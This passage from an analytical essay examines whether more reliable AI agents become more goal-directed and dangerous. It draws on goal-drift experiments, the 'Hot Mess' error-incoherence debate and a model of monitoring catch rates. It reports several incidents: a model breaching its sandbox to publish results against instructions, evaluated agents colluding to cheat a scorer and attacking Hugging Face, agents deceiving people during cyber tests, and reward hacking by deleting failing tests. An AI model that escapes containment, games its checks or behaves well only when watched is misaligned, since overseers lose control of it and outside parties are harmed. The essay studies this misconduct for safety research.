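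Katja Grace (2021) defends a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She rejects Shah's position and argues that there is still some pressure toward goal-directed behavior. Premise 2 doesn't depend on a theorem, so such pressure would be enough to worry about.

Current training methods may also supply a reason, which the theorems lack, to expect agents that care about outcomes, at least in the behavioural sense. If a developer rewards an agent for finished migrations, a version that steers towards finishing them will score well, while versions that go round in circles or only twitch will score badly. This is a good reason to expect such agents, and it doesn't depend on any of the disputed mathematics. But each reward covers one task, so it gives the agent a reason to finish the billing job and no obvious reason to bring an aim from that job into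 the next one.

### Two kinds of coherence

People on both sides often call goal-directed agents "coherent", and the word has caused some confusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how Hägele and colleagues measure error incoherence. One commenter on the post suggested separating two meanings of coherence. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much an agent can put together for one task.

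The commenter's example is Google, which is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees. Its teams duplicate each other's work and sometimes work against each other, but it can do far more than it could then. Similarly, a student who learns the theorems in a textbook without understanding how they fit with the rest of mathematics can solve more problems, but the new knowledge is less well connected to the old.

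A larger agent can have lower relative coherence than a smaller one but higher absolute coherence. Suppose a small agent could do 10 units of useful work if its parts cooperated perfectly, and it does 9. A larger agent could do 100, but it does only 50 because its parts often get in each other's way. Relative coherence is 90% for the small agent and 50% for the larger one, while absolute coherence is 9 for the small agent and 50 for the larger one.

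Absolute coherence has to rise as an agent gets better at long tasks, because a long task requires combining hundreds of steps to produce one result. Relative coherence doesn't have to rise, because each new skill increases both what the agent does and what it could do if it used all its skills well, and the second may grow faster. In that case, the agent would complete longer tasks while wasting a larger share of its potential.

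Another participant in the discussion points out that a very capable agent may be able to tolerate this waste. It can limit the damage from its disorganisation, and it may gain more by working on its projects than by getting organised. A more intelligent agent could then still overpower a better organised one. The participant adds that an agent with unlimited ambitions would have more reason to get organised first.

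A third participant describes an AI that could solve a huge range of familiar problems but couldn't combine those solutions to solve a new one. It would be very capable in one sense but have a very short time horizon. He considers this possibility irrelevant because AI companies are trying to build systems that stay on course for a long time. METR's explanation of why time horizons have grown suggests that the companies are succeeding.

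For premise 2, the distinction means that an agent can be skilled at long tasks without its various jobs serving one overall aim. The commenter who proposed it doubts that they usually will, since people get better at their projects and take up new ones without each project contributing to some grand plan. But he still regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous. If a person lives next to an anthill, has opinions about what the garden should look like, and is much more capable than the ants, the ants' wishes can stop mattering even if the person has no grand plan. That argument still requires the AI to have its own preferences, though they could be much messier than the single goal in the usual takeover story.

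### Experiments on goal drift

Several experiments show whether agents keep to an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the job of managing an investment fund in a simulation. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each stock served one goal or the other. The agents then received news articles and emails that pushed them towards the other goal, but never told them outright to change it. The researchers ran each version with 20 random seeds and compared the results with runs that had no such pressure:

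drift = aligned share of investment without pressure − aligned share with pressure

If an agent left alone put 80% of its available budget into stocks that suited its goal, but put in 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal of maximising profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift nearly disappeared when two added sentences said that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, responded most to the change. They had drifted more than the weaker models with the plain instructions and the profit goal. In this test, the more capable models were more sensitive to how firmly the user had set the goal, but they were not more attached to any goal.

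A harder version of the test required the agent to switch goals. Its real job was to reduce emissions, but it first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes). All the models were better at starting to buy the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

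To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew as the nonsense accumulated. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their past behaviour, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' adding task did. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

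*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on newer models. With firm instructions to maximise profit, every newer model kept to the goal for 30 steps of pressure, apart from small fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the goal and asked them to take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. After a longer record that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so every time.

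Many of the models that failed had correctly identified the new goal. They put new money into the right stocks but left their existing investments in place. In Soares's terms, they wanted the outcome weakly, because they steered towards it when that was easy but didn't remove the obstacles to it.

These experiments support the first link of premise 2 reasonably well. The newer agents are better than their predecessors both at long tasks and at keeping to an assigned goal when something pulls them away from it. But the agents faced only two possible goals, and the right action was usually clear. METR's long tasks are messier and can involve millions of tokens.

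An agent can also keep to a harmful goal. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages from the hospital's administration urged the agents to prioritize patients by severity instead. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first. This shows resistance to drift, but it is also a reason to worry about users who assign harmful goals.

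### Looking for goals that nobody assigned

None of these experiments shows an agent with a held goal in the sense that matters for takeover. Arike and colleagues note that they studied only goals given in instructions, not goals that models might have acquired in training. Still, some of the results are relevant to the second link.

In the switching test, making money was only a means to an end. Arike and colleagues included the test because they were interested in intrinsification, where an AI adopts something useful, such as money or power, as a permanent goal. The strongest model stopped making money most readily, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skill at pursuing goals tended to make them permanent. The agents that carried on seem to have done so through inertia. Inertia can be harmful, but reliability work tends to reduce this kind of fault.

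Another of Menon and colleagues' tests comes closer to correcting an agent mid-task. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they rewrote its original instructions to make the goal minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. An agent that ignores new instructions looks as if it holds the old goal, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some models ignored them deliberately. But GPT-5.1 resisted pressure to abandon its goal and still accepted a new one when the instructions changed, so an agent can resist pressure from outsiders and remain correctable by its operators. However, rewriting a prompt in a trading simulation is much milder than trying to shut down an agent that could prevent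 it, and Menon and colleagues warn that agents more robust to drift may resist correction.

A held goal might also appear as drift that always goes in the same direction. If an agent cared about the climate whatever its job was, it would drift from profit towards low emissions more easily than the reverse. This is roughly what happened with the plain instructions, where drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The models may have had a slight preference, or the environmental messages may just have been more persuasive, since a model had written both sets. Either way, a firmer instruction almost removed the effect. A held goal that weak wouldn't last through many tasks, let alone an operator's attempt to stop it.

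Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences more directly by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They reported that the choices of larger models fitted a single scale of value better. This would be some evidence for the second link, because nobody had assigned the values. What the answers measure is disputed, because a model that has to pick one of two options will do so even if it has no preference, and small changes of wording might change its pick. Thornley's test with the extra dollar could help. If a model chooses each of two outcomes about half the time, and slightly improving one of them makes no difference, the model has a gap in its preferences rather than a tie, because on a single scale the improvement would break the tie.

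A model could rank every outcome with perfect consistency when asked and still never act on that ranking while processing a company's invoices. Better evidence of goal-directedness would be an agent that obtains data it doesn't need while doing the invoices, does the same when scheduling meetings for a different user, and finds another way when someone blocks it. Such a habit is most likely to form during reinforcement learning on long tasks, because extra access will often help an agent finish. The fund simulations can't detect it because their agents could only trade stocks and look up information about them.

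## As errors become rarer, are the remaining ones more systematic?

An unwanted goal might show up in the pattern of an agent's mistakes, because an agent pursuing one should fail in the same way repeatedly, while slips should differ each time. Most reliability work removes slips, so repeated failures may make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Much of that increase would happen even in an agent with no goals, because removing slips raises the share of repeated failures even if their number stays the same.

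### What happens when variance falls

Error is squared bias plus variance, and error incoherence is the share of that error due to variance. Suppose again that the right estimate for a job is 10 hours. Half the time an agent answers 10.6, and the other half it answers 9.8. Its average answer is 10.2, so its bias is 0.2 and its squared bias is 0.04. Each answer is 0.4 away from the average, so its variance is 0.16.

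error = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20

error incoherence = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80

Now suppose a developer cuts the variance by 90% and leaves the bias alone.

error = 0.04 + 0.016 = 0.056

error incoherence = 0.016 / 0.056 ≈ 0.29

The agent now answers roughly 10.3 or 10.1. Its error is nearly three quarters smaller, but it always overestimates, whereas before it was sometimes too low. Bias's share of the error has risen from a fifth to about 71%. This increase follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show that the remaining bias is a goal, harmful or otherwise. The agent may be counting a step that the job doesn't need.

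The arithmetic is a little different for a test that an agent either passes or fails. A pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and p is the share of runs that pass.

squared bias = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = 1 − p

error incoherence = p

On a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate. An agent that passes 80% of the time has the same figures as the first estimator (0.04, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.80). If its pass rate rises to 95%, its error incoherence rises to 0.95, so its failures become rarer but count as more random.

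Over many tests, the result depends on whether the agent always fails some of them. GPT-5 always passed roughly a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its error incoherence would be about 0.17. If engineers then removed every slip from the mixed third, this would fall to zero, because every remaining failure would be on a task that GPT-5 never completes. So the remaining errors become more systematic if engineers remove enough of the slips without correcting the agent's consistent failures.

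### A survey about hot messes

In a 2023 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted that a very intelligent AI would pursue one goal consistently, because people are the most intelligent animals and still have inconsistent aims and self-defeating habits. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess".

To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew who had done research in machine learning, neuroscience or, most commonly, both. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, living creatures, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and AI models alike, the more intelligent entities were judged less coherent.

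The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that people might rate a crow as less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's actions. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that Sohl-Dickstein had classed a thermostat as extremely coherent, though it seems to pursue a goal only in the narrow conditions it was built for.

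Even if the pattern is real, it offers limited comfort, because a disorganised agent could still be more effective than an organised one, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* recommends asking how much a system influences its surroundings and treats coherence as less important.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of these opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tests included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

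Each model attempted each question or repair at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts for each, so the variance they measured there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random slips. If an agent made the same mistake every time it saw a certain prompt but answered correctly under the others, the mistake would still count partly as variance.

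Error incoherence rose in every task and for every leading model as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, its answer changed on almost every attempt. They picked this example because it was among the most variable, but it is hard to see a settled aim of self-preservation in answers that vary this much.

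Hägele and colleagues' main result was that error incoherence, the random share of a model's error, rises as tasks get harder, but they could easily have found the opposite. On a single pass-or-fail test, making the task harder lowers the pass rate and with it the error incoherence. A commenter on the critical LessWrong post thought the result was obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason for them to cause more deliberate misbehaviour. But this treats every honest mistake as variance, and if a model always gives the same wrong answer because it doesn't know any chemistry, its error is all bias.

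A more serious problem is that models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning, a pattern they call natural overthinking. They found much the same on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

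Another critic thought this comparison didn't settle the matter. On many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support almost any of them. Errors would then be more scattered after long reasoning because of the questions, and the scatter wouldn't be evidence about the models. A model might also reason for a long time because it is already confused, in which case the length would not be the cause of the errors.

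Raising the models' reasoning budgets through their settings improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model's errors more incoherent, which is a reason for some caution about what causes the correlation. Whatever its cause, the correlation is still useful for predicting how agents will fail. An agent has many chances to make a plausible mistake on a long job, and it may well make a different one next time.

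### Averaging away the variance

In one experiment, the researchers removed most of the variance deliberately. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, with each answer giving a probability for every option. They then averaged the probabilities over groups, or ensembles, of up to 32 answers, and compared ensembles of the same size with each other. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the ensemble, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same:

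error incoherence = (V / E) / (B² + V / E)

Here V is the variance of a single answer, B is the bias and E is the number of answers in the ensemble. Averaging ten independent estimates would produce the 90% cut in variance from the worked example. Averaging 32 would reduce error incoherence to about 0.11, and nearly all the remaining error would be the same 0.2-hour overestimate.

Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to work similarly. They note that ensembles are impractical for many agents, because an agent usually can't go back and take the same action 32 times. Still, the ensemble experiment is the closest they come to testing an agent after engineers have removed its variance. The remaining errors were wrong answers to science questions. They were systematic in that o4-mini tended to repeat them, but a gap in its knowledge of physics would be enough to explain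 the repetition.

### Do larger models fail more randomly?

The results for model size are less clear. For the Qwen3 family, the researchers grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) As the models got larger, bias fell at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, and the remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones.

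On the hardest MMLU questions, error incoherence also tended to rise with model size in the Gemma3 family, but not in Llama3. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained their own tiny models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. At every step, the procedure moves a fixed distance in the steepest downhill direction. The researchers generated 20,000 paths with this procedure, each 4,096 steps long, and trained the models to predict the next step from the current position. They then started each model at 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps from each, using its own predictions.

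A model had a large bias if its final positions clustered around the wrong point, and a large variance if they were spread widely. Bias and variance were both smaller in larger models, but bias fell much faster with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably.

The variance in this experiment came from the different starting points. The models always chose their most probable output, so a model started twice from the same point should follow the same path. The variance therefore isn't quite the same as an agent's inconsistency between identical runs.

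### Objections and revisions

RobertM's post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that error incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on how large the errors are. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error incoherence is close to 1 because almost all of its error is variance, yet it hardly ever misses its target by much. If that target were harmful to people, the high error incoherence would not protect them. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error incoherence of zero. Neither result matches what people ordinarily mean by "coherent".

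RobertM also objected to the claim that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". He thought that in most experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. For Gemma3, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest group. He accepted that the researchers could honestly have reported an effect of task length.

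Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He counted two settings in which greater intelligence clearly went with greater incoherence and a third with mixed results. However, the two clear results came from the 2023 survey and the experiment with tiny models, while the mixed result came from real language models. The survey is a poor guide here because its raters judged whether an entity acts on consistent goals, not how its errors divide between bias and variance. The evidence supports Sohl-Dickstein's narrower conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently make a model's errors less random.

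Another author of the paper accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. He distinguished this from the number of errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. He also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI.

Hägele and colleagues then revised both the paper and the accompanying blog post. The paper's abstract now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". In the blog post, they replaced a heading about larger models not becoming supercoherent with a plainer statement that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. They also now describe the results there as "a piece of evidence" about future failures rather than just "evidence", and they added a paragraph on the limits of their method. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for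 putting the post together hastily but continued to defend the paper.

He gave two main reasons. Measurements on small models have often predicted the behaviour of much larger ones, so he trusts them more than thought experiments about superintelligence. He would also rather face RobertM's nearly perfect model than one with the same amount of error in the form of bias. When RobertM's model pursued something it wasn't trained to pursue, different copies would pursue different things, and so would the same copy at different times. This seems right for accidental deviations from training but, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged, it doesn't apply if developers trained the model to pursue something harmful.

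### Which comes first, the skill or the aim?

David Johnston, who commented on RobertM's post, defended the experiment with tiny models on different grounds. Many arguments that AI could take over assume that an AI's skills will carry over to new situations better than its intended aims do. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, and its failures should be consistent because it would have little reason to vary its approach. Johnston mentions a game-playing program that learned to run to the right when its developers wanted it to collect a coin. It ran right skillfully even when the coin was somewhere else.

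If an advanced AI's aims carry over to unfamiliar situations as well as its skills do, it would be more likely to blunder there than to pursue the wrong thing competently. Its errors could then depend on chance or unimportant details. Bias fell faster than variance in the tiny models, which is some evidence for this picture, because the models seem to have found the target before they became good at reaching it. Johnston was not sure the experiment was a good test, and he thought a fair account would call the work extremely weak evidence about how AI that is much more capable will fail.

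The smaller models' bias is probably weak evidence that they learned a wrong aim. RobertM pointed out that a model can be biased because it lacks an ability, which is different from being inclined towards another outcome. Hägele and colleagues report that the smaller models lost the correct path at some point and then stagnated. Stopping in the wrong place is a bias, but it doesn't show that a model was aiming for that place. The coin program could learn the wrong aim because running right and reaching the coin went together during training. The smaller models had no such alternative to learn, because every example in their training data pointed to the same objective.

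Researchers could run a better test by training models of different sizes on tasks where two aims call for the same behavior, then giving them tasks where the aims conflict. This would show whether the larger models pursued the intended aim, consistently pursued the other one, or alternated between them.

### What training rewarded

Hägele and colleagues infer that safety researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and misspecified goals. In reward hacking, an AI gets its reward in a way its developers didn't want. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might delete the tests that fail. A goal is misspecified when the reward or the instructions describe something other than what people intended.

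The blog post's argument is that if a capable AI is unlikely to pursue a goal nobody trained it for, then more of the remaining danger comes from the goals people did train it for. RobertM rejected this argument because it depends on the results for model size, which he thought didn't support it. Even if they did, reward hacking could make up a larger share of the danger without becoming more common.

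The paper contains a better argument, in which Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

More training on the same objective can shrink the first part of bias, since it brings the agent closer to what the reward encourages. It can't shrink the second part, which comes from the reward itself. The researchers worry that as agents become more capable, variance and the first part of bias will both approach zero, leaving an agent that does exactly what it was trained to do, including anything the developers rewarded by mistake.

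This argument would hold even if the finding that long tasks produce scattered errors were wrong, because it describes what remains when training succeeds. The experiments don't test the argument. The researchers believe that none of their tasks had a seriously misspecified objective, so they couldn't observe the bias from such an objective becoming dominant.

Reward hacking might not appear as an error in measurements like these. Suppose the developers of the billing agent count a migration as successful if the tests pass, and the agent learns to delete failing tests. By their measure, its bias and variance are both zero. They would need an independent check, such as counting the invoices, to notice the problem. If the agent deleted failing tests only occasionally, work to make it more consistent would make it do so regularly, while the developers' figures kept improving.

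*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that agents go wrong for at least three reasons: they lose track of something important they read much earlier, they fail to look for a danger they could have found, or they understand the situation and still choose badly. It predicts that the first reason explains most of the scattered errors in long tasks, and that the third is the rarest so far. To test this, it proposes rerunning failed tasks with the crucial information repeated just before the decision. If failures persisted, the next step would be to give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. The paper would treat any failures that remained after both changes as real faults in the agent's values.

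He presents no results to support these predictions. Not all of his categories belong under variance, either. For example, an agent that never checks whether it is connected to the live database will make that mistake every time, which makes it a bias. But his proposed test would be useful on agents that have become very consistent, because it could separate repeated failures caused by poor memory or carelessness from those that would need a change in the agent's aims.

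### An agent with its variance removed

If engineers remove the variance from an agent's behavior, its average behavior remains. Any errors in that average may occur because the agent lacks a skill, misreads a certain kind of instruction, does what a bad reward taught it, or has a goal of its own. Splitting error into bias and variance doesn't distinguish these causes, because they all count as bias.

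Changing the circumstances can show whether a systematic error comes from pursuing a goal. Suppose one billing agent always mishandles dates in a particular format, and another always copies customers' records to an outside server. Both errors are pure bias. If someone converts the dates beforehand, the first agent's error disappears, and the agent won't seek out other dates to mishandle. If someone blocks the server and the second agent finds another route, it is steering towards an outcome. Hägele and colleagues didn't run such tests. They could measure bias only on tasks with a clear right answer, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can tell about hidden goals.

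A hidden goal could also escape measurement. RobertM complained that the paper leaves out AIs that behave well until they have a chance to achieve their goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such an AI would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. That is true if the measurements include times when it pursues its goal. If it behaves well whenever researchers are measuring, they will record only its accidental errors, and it will look well-meaning but incoherent.

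Removing variance can also change what an agent usually does. Averaging numerical estimates doesn't change their bias, but agents often have to choose between two actions, and a majority vote makes the more common choice even more common. Suppose an agent ignores a message telling it to stop in 60% of runs. If a developer tries to make it more consistent by having it decide nine times independently and follow the majority, it will ignore the message about 73% of the time, and with enough votes almost always. An agent that started at 40% would move towards always obeying. Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected are therefore only partly reassuring, because a developer who made them consistent without checking which answer was more common might settle the model on the wrong one.

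Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 treating a joint rise in intelligence and coherence as a warning that AI might be becoming dangerous in the way the takeover story describes. Error incoherence would be a poor warning sign, because successful reliability work can lower it in a harmless agent. Squared bias, measured on tests of what the agent tries to bring about, would be more informative. In the estimating example, squared bias is 0.04 both before and after the repair, so nothing about the agent's aim has changed. If squared bias rose while variance fell, developers would have a reason to look for a goal.

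## How far does unreliability limit dangerous agents now?

Premise 3 is that unreliability now restrains agents that would otherwise be dangerous. An agent that fails at most of its harmful projects does less damage than one that completes them, if somebody notices the failures and stops it. If nobody notices, it can start again. Agents in several 2026 tests kept trying for hours or days after their first attempts failed, and some reached real companies' systems.

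### A harmful project of 200 steps

Suppose a harmful project takes 200 steps and a single mistake ruins it. By the compounding formula, an agent that gets 97% of its steps right succeeds in 0.97^200, or 0.23%, of its attempts, about one in 440. An agent that gets 99% right succeeds in 13%, or about one in seven. The second agent is nearly 60 times as likely to succeed on each attempt.

Most projects allow more than one attempt. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c the chance that somebody catches a failed attempt and stops the agent for good. If an attempt fails and nobody catches it, the agent is back where it began. Its chance P of eventually succeeding is therefore

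P = q + (1 − q)(1 − c)P

P = q / (q + (1 − q)c)

If people catch half of the failed attempts, P is about 0.5% for the first agent and 24% for the second. The table gives P when they catch more or fewer.

| Failed attempts that somebody catches | Eventual success at 97% step accuracy | Eventual success at 99% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23% | 13% |
| Half | 0.5% | 24% |
| One in 20 | 4% | 76% |
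| One in 100 | 18% | 94% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The worse agent is almost harmless if people catch half of its failures. If they catch only one in 100, it is nearly as dangerous as the better agent is when watched much more closely. Errors protect people only if someone notices them; otherwise they just slow the agent down. With nobody watching, the worse agent needs about 306 attempts for an even chance of success, and the better agent needs about five.

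The model assumes that mistakes are independent. If an agent fails because it lacks a skill that the project requires, another 300 attempts may not help, so the danger is limited even when nobody is watching. The model also leaves out error recovery. If the first agent repaired two in three of its mistakes, it would be as dangerous as the second. Assuming unlimited attempts may overstate what an agent working alone can do, since it can run out of time or money, but it is a fair approximation when a company runs thousands of copies at once.

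The formula also treats failures as the only chances to catch the agent. Good monitoring can stop an attempt that is going well, which would lower every figure in the table. But people sometimes catch agents and then restart them without fixing the problem.

### Where mistakes still hold agents back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the clearest support for premise 3 from a developer. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Evidently, the earlier models had stayed contained partly because they gave up.

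Developers can't easily tell in advance how much protection unreliability still provides. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk update that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, and that long runs on a network were hard to test in a short time. A model that fails harmlessly in a one-day review may behave differently over a week of use.

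Agents are still erratic at work that calls for judgement. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used agents to analyse a large security incident and found them often unreliable and poor at judging what mattered. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which they cite, found the same weaknesses in agents compared with human experts. It also found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Their weaknesses therefore limited what they achieved more than what they attempted.

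On some tasks with a definite goal, mistakes no longer stop the best agents from succeeding. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers gave it strong security controls and no deliberate way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

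Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. An agent would need an effective step accuracy of about 99.9% to succeed 78% of the time in the 200-step model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, so these runs were surely longer than 200 steps. The median cost per success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so repeated attempts are becoming cheaper.

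METR's time horizons suggested that agents take a year or more to go from completing a task half the time to completing it reliably. But on Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding at every attempt in one generation. Nobody should therefore count on a long period in which agents can sometimes carry out a dangerous project but usually fail.

AISI's test left out most of what would normally catch an intruder. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team was watching the network or responding. The models' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In the formula's terms, the test measured q while keeping c close to zero. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security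 Centre cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Unreliability is no longer much of an obstacle to breaking into an unwatched network. It may still be a real obstacle to a takeover, which would presumably take much longer and require more judgement, especially about how people would react.

### When persistence is the fault

OpenAI gave its long-running model the fairly trivial job of improving the training of a small language model on a public benchmark, and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing the results on GitHub. Earlier models given the same job had failed to find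 a weakness and had given up on publishing.

OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged those still missed to be low in severity. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier.

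That statement covered internal use. A week earlier, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. This is impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and tried to work out how to cheat. About 700 joined the attack.

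Most of the agents seemed to want information about the program that would score their work. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, in solutions or other agents' runs in 89, and a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. But they found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their actions were out of scope, and that ethical hesitation very rarely limited those actions.

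The attack also didn't fit several assumptions of the 200-step model, and most of the differences helped the agents. Each agent's discoveries became available to all the others, so their attempts weren't independent. Agents with little left to gain from their own tasks volunteered for risky experiments, and some crashed their own runs but gave the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached.

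The communication also resumed after OpenAI caught the agents. On 4 July, heavy activity from earlier agents caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff investigated. The company cleared the system the agents had used to leave messages and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the next day, new agents were communicating again.

The agents also made many mistakes. They were overconfident in their theories about why their environments kept resetting. They spent days looking for a way round a check that OpenAI's set-up did not contain, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. Many of them could have passed with an answer they had found within hours. If they had understood the set-up better, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened, because they would have cheated successfully and stopped.

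The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Most of the leading agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents' mistakes may have kept them from achieving their aim but did little to protect Hugging Face.

AISI had a similar incident when it ran seven models through two simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. It disclosed afterwards that agents had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the others by another developer's models. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI said the agents kept searching for a way through when the objective was difficult, and some of the routes they found involved trying to deceive people.

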